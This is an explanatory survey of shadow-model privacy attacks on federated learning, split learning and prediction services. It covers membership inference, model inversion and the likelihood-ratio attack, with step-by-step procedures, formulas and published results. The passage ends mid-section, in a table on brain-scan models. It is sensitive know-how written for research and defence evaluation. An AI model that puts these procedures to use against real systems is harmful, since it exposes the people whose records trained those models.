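# Shadow models in privacy attacks on collaborative learning

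## Collaborative learning and what a shadow model is for

Collaborative learning methods let several parties train or run one machine-learning model without sharing their data. For example, a single hospital may have too few scans to train a good diagnostic model, and privacy law and the limits of patient consent prevent it from pooling them with other hospitals' scans. In collaborative learning, the parties keep their records and exchange numbers derived from them, either changes to the model's parameters or the outputs of one of its middle layers. These numbers still contain information about the original data. Since about 2018, researchers have published many attacks in which one participant uses them to recover information about the people or images in another participant's data.

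Many of these attacks depend on a shadow model, which the attacker trains to behave like a model belonging to the victim, called the target model. The target model may be a whole network or only the layers of a shared network that the victim keeps private. Some papers call the shadow model a "surrogate". The shadow model's purpose depends on what each system hides.

### Three ways to share one network

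In *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, He, Zhang and Lee (2019) attacked LeNet-5, a small network that identifies the handwritten digit in an image. It has five main layers. The first two are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns such as edges. The last three are fully connected, so every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Training adjusts the parameters of all five layers to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. The gradient gives the direction of each adjustment.

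In federated learning every participant has a copy of all five layers. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *The Federation Strikes Back*, a survey of attacks and defences, describe how a training round goes. A central server picks some of the available clients (the parties with data) and sends them the current parameters. Each client trains the network on its own data for one or more steps and returns an update, which is either a gradient or the changed parameters. The server then forms a weighted average of the updates and applies it to the shared model:

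new parameters = old parameters + w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₖ·uₖ

where uᵢ is the update from client i and wᵢ its weight. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving. A federation of hospitals or banks may have 5 to 10 clients in a round, one of phones hundreds or thousands.

Split learning cuts the network in two. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) sets out the main forms with hospitals in mind. In the ordinary form, the client runs its data through the first layers, up to a chosen cut layer, and sends the outputs to the server. Many papers call these outputs, the intermediate features, smashed data. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, and propagates the gradient back to the cut. It sends the gradient at the cut to the client, which uses it to update its own layers. With LeNet-5 cut after the second convolutional layer, the client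 keeps two layers and the server has three. Split learning is attractive because it needs little computation from the client. With 100 clients training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Vepakomma and colleagues reported about 0.15 teraflops of computation per client, against 29.4 for federated learning.

In the ordinary form, the server has the correct labels, which it needs to compute the loss (*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, 2023). But a label may be the most sensitive item in a medical record, so the U-shaped form gives the end of the network back to the client. In LeNet-5, the client would run the two convolutional layers and the final fully connected layer, and the server would run only the two layers between them. The whole network is h(g(f(x))), where the client holds f and h and the server holds g.

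Collaborative inference splits a trained model in the same way. A phone or camera runs the first layers on a new image and a cloud server runs the rest, which saves battery and memory on the device. A new input should be harder to recover than a training record because no training takes place, so the cloud receives no gradients. He and colleagues add that the model's parameters do not depend on the new input, and that the input need not resemble other inputs in any way an attacker could exploit.

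The table sets out what each party sees when LeNet-5 is the shared network.

| Setting and party | Layers it holds | What it receives | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning, server | all five | each client's update, round after round | the clients' data |
| Federated learning, client | all five | the new shared parameters | other clients' data and separate updates |
| Ordinary split learning, server | last three | features and labels | inputs, the client's parameters |
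| Ordinary split learning, client | first two | the gradient at the cut | the server's parameters |
| U-shaped split learning, server | third and fourth | features, and gradients from the client's last layer | inputs, labels, the final loss, the client's parameters |
| U-shaped split learning, client | first two and last | the server's outputs, and the gradient at the cut | the server's parameters |
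| Collaborative inference, cloud | last three | features | inputs, the device's parameters |
| Collaborative inference, device | first two | the final answer | the cloud's parameters |

The row for the U-shaped server follows *LightSplit* (2026), a paper on defending split learning that uses the U-shaped form throughout because it gives the attacker the least information. The row for the federated server assumes a plain protocol, but clients can also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server read only the sum of their updates.

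An attacker in any of these roles is either honest-but-curious or malicious. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. To the victim, the training run looks exactly as it would without an attack. A malicious party departs from the protocol. Zhao and colleagues mention servers that alter the parameters or architecture they send out, and clients that submit false updates. In split learning, a malicious server can return gradients that steer the client's layers towards features that are easy to invert. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) calls this attack feature-space hijacking. A shadow model suits an honest-but-curious attacker especially well because the attacker can train it in private.

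### What the attacker is after

*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a review that puts the field's definitions into a common form, distinguishes several attack goals, three of which matter most here. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training set. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a particular infection, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Attribute inference means deducing an undisclosed sensitive property when the attacker already knows part of a record or whose it is. Reconstruction means recovering the raw input, such as the image from which a set of features was computed.

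A related attack, property inference, tries to learn a fact about a whole dataset, such as the share of women in it. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that this poses no significant privacy risk because the fact isn't about any particular person, but makes an exception for federated learning, where one client's dataset may cover only one person or a few. For example, if the client is someone's phone, a property of the dataset is an attribute of the phone's owner.

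### How to score an attack

Researchers usually score membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, flips a fair coin, and shows the attacker either a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker guesses which. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so attack accuracy starts from a baseline of 50%, and an accuracy of 60% is a much smaller achievement than it sounds. Salem and colleagues recommend rescaling the result as an advantage:

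advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

which turns 60% accuracy into 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline matters even more for attributes. If 70% of the people in a dataset share an attribute, an attacker who always guesses that they have it scores 70% without touching the model.

Accuracy has a second weakness, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same accuracy, but the first seriously violates the privacy of the users it identifies, while the second is useless.

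Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a simple real attack, which guesses "member" whenever the loss on a record is low. Against an image classifier it reached 60% accuracy. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. They proposed reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack correctly flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly flags), such as 0.1%. The low-loss attack scored zero by that measure. An attack with a true-positive rate of 1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% finds few members, but when members and non-members are equally common, it flags about ten members for each non-member. Many earlier papers report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether the attacker could have identified any member with confidence.

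For reconstructed images the usual scores are PSNR and SSIM. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the two images pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

in decibels, where 255 is the brightest value a pixel can take. At 40 dB the typical pixel is off by about 2.5 brightness levels, at 20 dB by about 25 and at 10 dB by about 80. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in a way meant to follow human perception, and He and colleagues use it on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher is closer on both.

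The threshold for recognizability is a matter of judgement. In their 2019 paper, He and colleagues treated an image with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognizable. In the later journal version, *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, He, Zhang and Lee counted an image as recognizable if its PSNR was above 10 dB or its SSIM was above 0.3. However, a low score is weak evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which recovered images with a PSNR under 12 dB and an SSIM under 0.2 still improved the accuracy of models trained on them.

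### The two jobs of a shadow model

A federated client may want to know whether a certain image was in another client's training set. It has the full shared LeNet-5 and can run the image through it, but it doesn't know how to interpret the result. An output of 97% confidence might indicate that the image was in the training set, or the network might be that confident on any clear digit. The client can't check which is true because it has no list of the images in the other client's training set.

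A shadow model supplies the missing examples. The attacker divides its own data in half, trains a LeNet-5 on one half, and runs both halves through the trained model. Because the attacker knows which images were used for training, it can label each output "member" or "non-member". It trains a second, smaller model, the attack classifier, on these labelled outputs, then applies that classifier to the target model's outputs.

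Shadow training began with a property inference attack in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013). Ateniese, Felici and colleagues trained many classifiers on datasets with and without a chosen property, then trained a meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), by Shokri and colleagues, applied the idea to membership inference.

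Attackers usually need to train many shadow models on different samples, because how a network treats a given record depends partly on chance and on which other records were in the training set. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) identifies the computation this requires as a practical limit on attacking large targets. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds that the attacker needs many samples from the right distribution. Carlini and colleagues replaced the attack classifier with a statistical test. They used shadow models to estimate the distribution of the loss on a particular record when the record is in the training set and when it is not. To reduce the number of shadow models needed, they assumed that both distributions are bell curves, so they only had to estimate a mean and a variance for each. The attacker then checks which curve makes the target model's loss on the record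 more likely.

Shadow models are also used in split learning and collaborative inference, where the server receives features f(x) and tries to recover the image x, but the client holds f. If the server had f, it could use either of two methods described in *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). In optimization-based inversion, it would start from a blank image and adjust the pixels until the image's features matched the ones it received. In training-based inversion, it would run many of its own images through f and train a decoder to map features back to images. A shadow model of the client's layers, or shadow client, can replace f in both methods. Shabbir and colleagues call it a pseudo-client. The query-free attack by He and colleagues builds one by training new first layers to work with the later layers that the cloud already holds.

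The two jobs require different kinds of similarity to the target. To produce labelled examples, a shadow model only has to treat members and non-members differently in the way the target does, and averaging over many models smooths out the errors of each. A shadow client has to reproduce the target's features themselves. Two sets of first layers can support equally good digit recognition but arrange their features differently, in which case a decoder trained on one will return nonsense for the other. The server is helped mainly by its own fixed layers, because they work properly only on features arranged roughly as the real client arranges them.

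### What the attacker may lack

He et al. sorted attackers by which of five things they had. Each one an attacker lacks changes what a shadow model has to make up for.

- The target's parameters. An attacker who has them has white-box access and needs no shadow client, since it can invert the real layers. He and colleagues did this without training data or queries.
- The target's structure, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Without it the attacker must guess an architecture for the shadow model. An attacker who knows the structure but not the parameters has what Salem and colleagues call grey-box access.
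- Permission to query, meaning to submit inputs of its own choice and observe what comes out. With it, an attacker can collect pairs of inputs and features and train a decoder on them directly. Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019), in *GAMIN*, even trained a surrogate on a target's answers to random noise and machine-generated images, with no knowledge of its data or structure. In split learning and collaborative inference the client chooses the inputs, so the server is usually query-free.
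- The training data. Some experiments grant the attacker a part of the victim's own training set, and the size of that share, as a count and as a percentage, is the first thing to check in judging how realistic they are.
- The distribution of the training data. An attacker who knows it can gather auxiliary data, which are examples of the same or a similar kind that do not belong to the victim. Salem and colleagues note that most membership attacks assume such data. According to Shabbir and colleagues, attacks on split learning can succeed when the attacker's data only resemble the client's.

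He and colleagues concluded in 2019 that a query-free attacker could do without the first four but needed the last, because without any idea of the distribution it had nothing to train a shadow client on. Some later attacks on split learning also work without auxiliary data, for instance by assuming that the server knows the structure of the client's layers.

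## Membership inference against a prediction service

A company can sell a model's predictions without releasing the model. Customers send a record and get back a list of probabilities, one for each class. An attacker posing as a customer sees no gradients, features or parameters, so it has less information than most participants in collaborative learning. But it can submit any record it likes, and by 2016 researchers had shown that this was enough to tell many members of a training set from non-members. Attacks by participants in federated learning build on this simpler case.

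### The attack step by step

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri and colleagues attacked neural networks they had trained themselves and models they had trained through two commercial services, Google Prediction API and Amazon ML. Neither service revealed what type of model it built. One dataset held 197,324 shopping histories, each a list of 600 products marked "bought" or "not bought". The researchers grouped the histories into 100 shopping styles and had Google's service train a model on 10,000 of them to predict a shopper's style. The attack on that model had four steps.

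1. The attacker trains k shadow models through the same service, each on 10,000 histories that the target never saw. Here k was 20.
2. It sends each shadow model its own training records and labels the outputs "in". Then it sends 10,000 records that the shadow model has not seen and labels those outputs "out". Twenty shadow models yield 400,000 labelled outputs.
3. It sorts the outputs by the record's true class and trains a separate attack classifier for each class, because a model's usual level of confidence varies from class to class.
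4. It sends the record it cares about to the target and passes the answer to the attack classifier for that record's class, which returns the probability that the record was "in".

The attacker doesn't need to know the target model's type or structure, since the same service will presumably build the shadow models in the same way. The attacker does need data to train them, and with the target's training and test records set aside, it could draw on about 177,000 histories, roughly 17.7 times the size of the target's training set.

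The attack on Google's model had a precision of 93.5% (the share of flagged records that were members) and a recall of 99.4% (the share of members that were flagged). Half of the test records were members, so guessing would have given a precision of 50%. Amazon's service, in its default settings, produced a model that leaked less. The attack's median precision across classes was 74% on Amazon's model, compared with 94% on Google's.

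The same attack failed on other targets. When Shokri and colleagues grouped the shopping histories into two styles instead of 100, precision fell to 0.505. It was 0.517 on handwritten digits and 0.503 on census records. Overfitting explains much of this. The 100-style model correctly classified 99.9% of its training records but only 65.9% of new ones, while the census model was about 84% accurate on both. A model with more classes also gives the attacker more numbers to use. But overfitting can't explain everything, because one of the Amazon models had a wider gap between training and test accuracy than Google's model and still leaked less.

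### Where the shadow data come from

An attacker without real shopping histories can generate synthetic ones by querying the target. The attacker picks a class, say style 12, and starts from a random record. It flips 128 of the 600 products at random, queries the target again, and keeps the change unless the probability of style 12 has fallen. After about ten rejections in a row, it halves the number of flips to narrow the search, down to a minimum of four. Once style 12 is the target's top answer with a probability above 0.2, the attacker keeps the record with a chance equal to that probability, and otherwise continues searching. The attacker assumes that records the target classifies confidently resemble its training records. Each finished record took 156 queries on average. Shokri and colleagues made 30,000 of them to train eight shadow models, which works out to about 4.7 million queries,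 enough that the service's operator might well notice.

Population statistics are easier to use. If the attacker knows what share of shoppers buys each product, it can create synthetic shopper records by selecting each product independently at that rate. The combinations of purchases are unrealistic because the method ignores which products people tend to buy together, but the attacker can generate as many records as it likes without querying the target model. Shokri and colleagues generated 187,300 records and trained 20 shadow models on them.

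The attacker may also hold real records from a slightly different population. Shokri and colleagues simulated this with the location histories of Foursquare users in Bangkok, replacing 10% or 20% of the features in the shadow data with random values. The target model was trained on 1,200 records, and the attacker trained 60 shadow models.

| Target and shadow data | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
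|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, real records | 0.935 | 0.994 | 96% |
| Purchases, synthesised by querying | 0.896 | 0.526 | 73% |
| Purchases, population statistics | 0.795 | 0.991 | 87% |
| Locations, real records | 0.678 | 0.98 | 76% |
| Locations, 10% noise | 0.666 | 0.99 | 75% |
| Locations, 20% noise | 0.613 | 1.00 | 68% |

The accuracy column can be calculated from the other two because half of the test records were members. The paper's introduction instead reports 90% accuracy for fully synthetic data, a figure that matches the precision in the second row. The attack missed nearly half of the members, so its accuracy was closer to 73%, lower than with crude population statistics.

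Synthesis by querying worked worst on rare classes. Where a shopping style made up less than 0.6% of the training set, precision could drop below 0.1, because the search seldom found a convincing example. Shokri and colleagues doubted that the method would work on high-resolution images, where there are far too many possible inputs to search. Noise of 10% barely changed the attack's results. At 20%, the attack flagged every member, but also about 63% of the non-members.

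A service can also return only the top class, without probabilities. On a neural network trained locally on the purchase data, this cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66%. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) describes a way around this restriction that uses the shadow model differently. The attacker uses the target to label their own records, trains a shadow model on those labels, and then computes the candidate record's loss on the shadow model instead of on the target. This works only if the shadow model learns from the labels alone to reproduce the target's different behaviour on members and non-members.

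### One shadow model, and data from elsewhere

Training dozens of models through a paid service is expensive. Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, tested how many an attacker needs. They gave the attacker twice as many records as the target had been trained on. The attacker used half of them to train a single shadow model and kept the other half as non-members. One attack classifier replaced the hundred separate ones, and it received only the three highest probabilities in descending order. Against a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, this attack reached a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for the version with ten shadow models. It did about as well when the shadow model had a different architecture from the target.

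They then tested the attack without similar data. A shadow model trained on posts from internet newsgroups produced an attack classifier that scored 0.94 and 0.93 against the same photograph model. Sorting the probabilities helps here because it removes the information about which class the highest one belongs to. The classifier learns that an overfitted model tends to give members one very high probability and non-members a flatter spread, which is true for both text and photographs. On several datasets, Salem and colleagues could do without a shadow model and set a threshold on the highest probability instead.

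The attacker's data still matter. The CIFAR-100 target classified only 22% of new images correctly. It had memorised its training images and learned little else, so an attacker could use almost any overfitted shadow model to learn how to recognise them. When Salem and colleagues trained the target with dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, the attack with one shadow model fell from 0.95 on both measures to 0.61 and 0.60, while the target's accuracy fell by one point. An attacker can learn from a newsgroup model what memorisation looks like in general, but not how a model that had never seen a particular photograph would respond to it, which the more precise attacks depend on.

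### The likelihood ratio attack

A high probability may mean only that a record is easy to predict, and some records are much easier than others. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) notes that early attacks applied one threshold to every record, and that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves the results. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), a statistical test by Carlini and colleagues, uses shadow models to do this.

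The attacker takes p, the probability that a model gives to the record's correct class, and turns it into a score:

s = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 73% becomes a score of 1, and 98% becomes a score of 4. Raw probabilities bunch up near 100%, but the scores that different models give to one record roughly follow a bell curve. From shadow models trained with and without the record, the attacker computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores in each group. Then it obtains the target's score s and computes

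Λ = N(s; μᵢₙ, σᵢₙ²) / N(s; μₒᵤₜ, σₒᵤₜ²)

where N(s; μ, σ²) is the height of the normal (bell) curve at s. The top line is the density of the target's score if the record was in the training set, and the bottom line is its density if the record was not. The attacker answers "member" when Λ exceeds a threshold that it chose to keep false positives rare. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, thresholding the true likelihood ratio is the best possible test at any given false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates that test, since it reduces the whole model to a single score and assumes that the curves are normal.

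Suppose that the "in" models give a record a mean score of 4, the "out" models give it a mean of 1, and both standard deviations are 1. The target's score is 4. This is the peak of the "in" curve and three standard deviations above the mean of the "out" curve, so

Λ = e⁰ / e^(−(4 − 1)² / 2) = e^4.5 ≈ 90

and the score is about 90 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. A score of 2.5 is halfway between the two means and gives a ratio of 1, which tells the attacker nothing.

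The "in" models are a burden, because the attacker has to train new ones whenever it wants to test records that its existing models did not include. An offline version of LiRA, which Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, use as their benchmark, needs only "out" models. The attacker computes how often a non-member would score at least as high as the target did:

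1 − Φ((s − μₒᵤₜ) / σₒᵤₜ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a point. In the example a score of 4 gives 0.13%, so the attacker can be fairly confident that the record was a member.

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA on a CIFAR-10 classifier that labeled 92% of new images correctly, which made it far more accurate than the models in the earlier experiments. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found ten times as many members as previous attacks.

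### When the shadow models are wrong

All of this assumes that the "out" models respond to a record as the target would if it had never seen it. Suppose they don't, and the target's true "out" mean is 2.5 instead of 1. This could happen if the victim trained on more data than the attacker has, since its model would then handle unfamiliar records with more confidence. A score of 2.5 is now exactly what a non-member should get. The correct ratio is

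Λ = e^(−(2.5 − 4)² / 2) / e⁰ = e^(−1.125) ≈ 0.32

so a non-member is about three times as likely as a member to produce this score, while the attacker still calculates 1 and regards the evidence as neutral. The error is worse where the attacker feels most certain. At a score of 4 the true ratio is about 3, against the 90 it calculates. If it flags every such record with a score of 4 or more, it expects to flag 0.13% of non-members and will actually flag 6.7%, about fifty times as many.

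*Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) tested this kind of mismatch. Bai and colleagues made extra shadow models with little computation by deleting random parameters from ones they had already trained, and measured how much their scores overlapped with the target's. LiRA became weaker as this overlap fell. They also found that shadow models help most when each one trains on a different sample of the data. An attacker with few records will struggle to meet either condition, because small samples produce poor models and a small pool forces the samples to share records.

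In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the shadow set, making it as large as the victim's training set, a quarter of its size, or an eighth. They studied models that a company installs on its users' devices, and whether a protected area of an Arm processor can hide the parameters from an attacker who controls the rest of the device. An attacker who can read the parameters has white-box access and can feed the attack classifier the loss and gradients for each record. If the processor hides the parameters, the attacker sees only the predicted label. They tried both attackers on two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, with three datasets.

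They report that the attacker's success fell by an average of 12.4% for AlexNet and 4.2% for ResNet18. Because this comes straight after their description of the smaller shadow sets, it is easy to read as the cost of having less data. In fact the two figures are the gap, in percentage points, between white-box and label-only access, averaged over all three shadow sizes and all three datasets. To find the effect of less data, one has to go back to the individual success rates and average them separately for each shadow size:

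| Target and access | Shadow set 100% of training set | 25% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, white-box | 80.2% | 77.2% | 72.3% |
| AlexNet, label only | 71.3% | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| ResNet18, white-box | 82.0% | 82.1% | 79.9% |
| ResNet18, label only | 78.7% | 74.3% | 76.6% |

With an eighth of the data, the attacker lost on average between 8 and 12 points against AlexNet and about 2 against ResNet18. Some of the individual results are erratic. White-box success against AlexNet on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.8% to 65.4% to 57.3%, ending below the label-only attacker's 67.9% with the same small shadow set. An attack classifier with more inputs may need more training examples. On CIFAR-100, the label-only attack on AlexNet dropped from 76% to 50%, no better than guessing, when the shadow set shrank to a quarter. Against ResNet18 it fell from 85.8% to 73.3%, then rose to 80.9%, so any single figure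 could be off by several points. Abdollahi and colleagues report only overall success rates, which don't show whether an attacker with little data can still identify anyone with confidence.

Shailesh K (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, attacked models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, whereas most language models predict the next word. Each target model had 600 million parameters and was fine-tuned on 1,000 texts from one of six sources, such as arXiv papers or GitHub code. The attacker fine-tuned three shadow models, each on about as many texts as the target. The main signal was how the loss changed as the share of hidden words rose from 5% to 50%, because a model can reconstruct a memorised text with low loss even when many words are missing.

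Shailesh K scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member (random guessing scores 0.5). The three shadow models gave a mean AUC of 0.858, close to the 0.878 of an attack classifier trained on the target's true membership labels. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the shadow attack found 19.5% of members and the classifier with true labels found 27.4%. On GitHub code, the shadow attack had an AUC of 0.755, lower than the 0.795 of an earlier method that uses no shadow models.

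In these experiments, the attacker could read the target's internal states, though eight features based on the loss and the model's uncertainty did nearly as well as the full set of 46. The shadow pool covered the same six sources as the targets, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack works with dissimilar data, even though the abstract describes the shadow data as coming from unrelated domains. Each test used 300 non-members, so a 1% false-positive rate means three false alarms.

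### Fewer shadow models, or none

Each shadow model adds to the computation LiRA requires, but using fewer weakens the attack, most of all at low false-positive rates. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, 128 shadow models of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 took 30.7 hours to train. With them, LiRA had an AUC of 0.95 and found 55% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With four shadow models, training took one hour and the AUC was still 0.90, but LiRA found only 34% of members at the same false-positive rate.

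*Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* proposes SHAPOOL, which saves time by training many shadow models inside one network. For a ResNet18, the network has four layers of four interchangeable blocks, and any path that uses one block per layer counts as a shadow model, giving 4⁴ = 256 possible models that share most of their parts. During training, each path receives its own random selection of the data, and a penalty discourages paths from giving similar answers. A short round of further training then makes the chosen paths behave more like independent models. Four such networks, with 64 paths drawn from each, took 3.9 hours to train and found 53% of members, almost as many as the 128 separate models. A single network took an hour and found 42%. The savings were similar for other architectures, though on VGG16 the share of members found fell from 36% to 31%. According to the paper, the method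 may do worse when the attacker has little data, because the combined network has more parameters to train.

RMIA, which Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri published in 2024, makes better use of each shadow model. While LiRA compares a model trained with the record to one trained without it, RMIA compares it to a model trained with some other record in its place (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*). The attacker repeats this for many other records, which takes more queries but only one to four extra models (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*). Another approach replaces the shadow models with a regression model that learns what scores non-members usually get. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 27.7% of members on ImageNet, a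 large collection of photographs, but only 0.18% on CIFAR-10, barely better than chance.

Rita, Zhang and Tramèr train no extra models. They estimate the "out" curve for a photograph from the target's own scores on similar photographs, which they either pick from a test set or generate with an image model. These photographs have to be close to the original but not near-copies, because if the target has memorised the original, a near-copy will also score high and shift the "out" curve towards the "in" curve. Their best version found 85% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 97% for offline LiRA and 23% for an attack that uses only the loss.

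Those rates are far higher than an attacker could expect on ordinary photographs. Rita and colleagues gave the 500 test images wrong labels before training, which forces a model to memorise them. Their best version also scores the similar photographs on a copy of the target saved early in training, before it had memorised much. A company checking its own model has such copies, but a customer of a prediction service normally does not.

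Dorseuil and colleagues also write for the model's owner. They wanted to find the most exposed records in a training set from a single trained model. For linear regression, they proved that the expected difference between a record's loss when it is left out and its loss when it is included is approximately

2ε²h / (n − p)

where ε is the error that even the true underlying relationship would make on the record, h measures how unusual its inputs are, n is the number of training records and p the number of features. The most exposed records are therefore both unusual and hard to predict, and the exposure of each one shrinks as the training set grows. For deep networks they apply a similar calculation to the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the 5% of records with the highest scores included about 63% of the 1% that LiRA found easiest to identify. On CIFAR-100 the figure was about 37%, and for one text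 classifier it was under 10%, where chance would give 5%. The calculation ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training 200 shadow models. It needs the model's internals and the training data, so it helps an owner decide which records to worry about and is of little use to an outsider.

### How serious the threat is

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that researchers have overestimated the threat from membership inference. They reviewed 13 attacks on 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and set four conditions for an attack to count as a real threat. The target model must not be badly overfitted, and they generously allow a gap of up to ten points between training and test accuracy. Its accuracy must be within 5% of the best known for its task, since nobody would deploy a much worse model. The attack itself must be reliable and practical to run. Only 10 of the 37 combinations with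 enough information met the overfitting condition, and 12 of 50 met the accuracy condition. No attack met all four.

Their test of reliability deals with a weakness in most published results. Researchers usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members, but in practice most of the records an attacker might try will be non-members. If a share π of them are members, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

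where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The attack by Shokri and colleagues on CIFAR-100 had a precision of 97% in a balanced test. If only one candidate in ten is a member, that drops to 78%. Jebreel and colleagues required 95% under the same assumption, and 16 of the 61 combinations reached it.

LiRA does well on this test, which is the main reply to the review. By the review's own figures, LiRA finds 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. The formula gives a precision of 99.6% if one candidate in ten is a member, and about 96% if one in a hundred is. Carlini and colleagues score attacks at low false-positive rates because those few people are exposed even if the other 98% are safe.

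But a real attacker may be unable to choose a threshold that gives such a low false-positive rate. Researchers know who the members are and can find the right threshold afterwards, while an attacker has to set it using shadow models, with the risk of error that the worked example shows. In a 2026 re-test of LiRA, Jebreel and colleagues set the threshold this way, used targets trained to avoid overfitting, and assumed that members were rare. They report that the attack's effectiveness collapsed and that repeated runs often flagged different records. They also cite evidence that false positives rise when the attacker's data differ from the victim's. So LiRA can show that a model exposes some of its training records, but an outsider may not be able to tell which of the flagged records are members.

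Their other arguments are weaker. They argue that membership can't reveal a sensitive attribute with certainty unless the training set covers a whole population, in which case everyone already knows who is in it. But they accept that revealing membership alone can violate privacy when the dataset comes from somewhere such as an addiction clinic. They also classify any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, whatever the size of the models. Yet Bai and colleagues trained 128 copies of a small image classifier in little more than a day, and SHAPOOL reduced that to four hours. The objection is much stronger for large language models.

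How far the review's conclusion applies to collaborative learning depends on how well the shared models generalise. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel et al., 2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new records to its loss on training records. A model's owner can check this ratio without running an attack. Jebreel and colleagues expect it to be low in practice because modern systems train on large and varied datasets. That may not hold for hospitals that join a federation because each has too few scans.

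## Membership inference by a participant in federated learning

A hospital in a federation is in a stronger position to infer membership than a customer of a prediction service. The server sends the hospital the complete shared model in every round, so the hospital doesn't need to imitate the model. It can privately run any record through its copy, inspect the gradients and the outputs of the middle layers, and compare copies from different rounds.

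Shokri's attacker trained shadow models because it had no labelled examples of the target model's outputs for members and non-members. A participant in federated learning can produce some, because the records it trained on are members of the shared model's training set and any records it held back are non-members. It can run both groups through the shared model, label the outputs, and train an attack classifier on them without any shadow model.

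The participant's own data limits both the number of these examples and how well they represent the attack's targets. A clinic with 200 patients has at most 200 known members, and every record it holds back as a non-member is one fewer to train on. The attack also targets patients elsewhere, who may be older or have different illnesses. If the shared model responds differently to such patients, the classifier can mistake that difference for a sign of membership.

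### Brain scans at eight sites

*Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on models that estimate a person's age from a brain MRI.

The scans came from healthy people in UK Biobank, a large British health research database. Gupta and colleagues divided 8,356 training scans among eight simulated sites and kept another 2,090 for testing. They split the training scans in three ways. In the first, every site had the same number of scans and the same mix of ages. In the second, the numbers were equal but the ages differed from site to site, and in the third both differed. With an equal split, each site had about 1,044 scans, or 12.5% of the federation's training set, so an attacking site had as many scans as any single victim.

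Each site attacked each of the other seven, which makes 56 pairs. The attack had four steps.

1. The attacker takes up to 1,000 of its own training scans as members and the same number of unseen scans as non-members.
2. It runs them through the shared models from the last five rounds. For each scan it records the predicted age, the true age, the size of the gradient in each layer, and the full gradients of the layers near the output.
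3. It trains an attack classifier on these numbers.
4. It applies the classifier to a mixture of the victim's training scans and other unseen scans, where guessing would be right half the time.

The sites trained on all their scans, so the unseen scans came from the study's common test set. This favours the attacker, because a real participant would have to find its own unseen scans.

Gupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its accuracy exceeded 50%, and their published averages cover only the successful attacks. The table gives their results for a network that processes each scan in three dimensions. The last column is calculated from their figures for individual pairs and includes the unsuccessful attacks.

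| How the sites' data differed | Successful pairs | Average accuracy, successful pairs | Average accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same numbers, same ages | 56 of 56 | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Same numbers, different ages | 28 of 56 | 61.0% | about 49% |
| Different numbers, different ages | 25 of 56 | 64.1% | about 49% |

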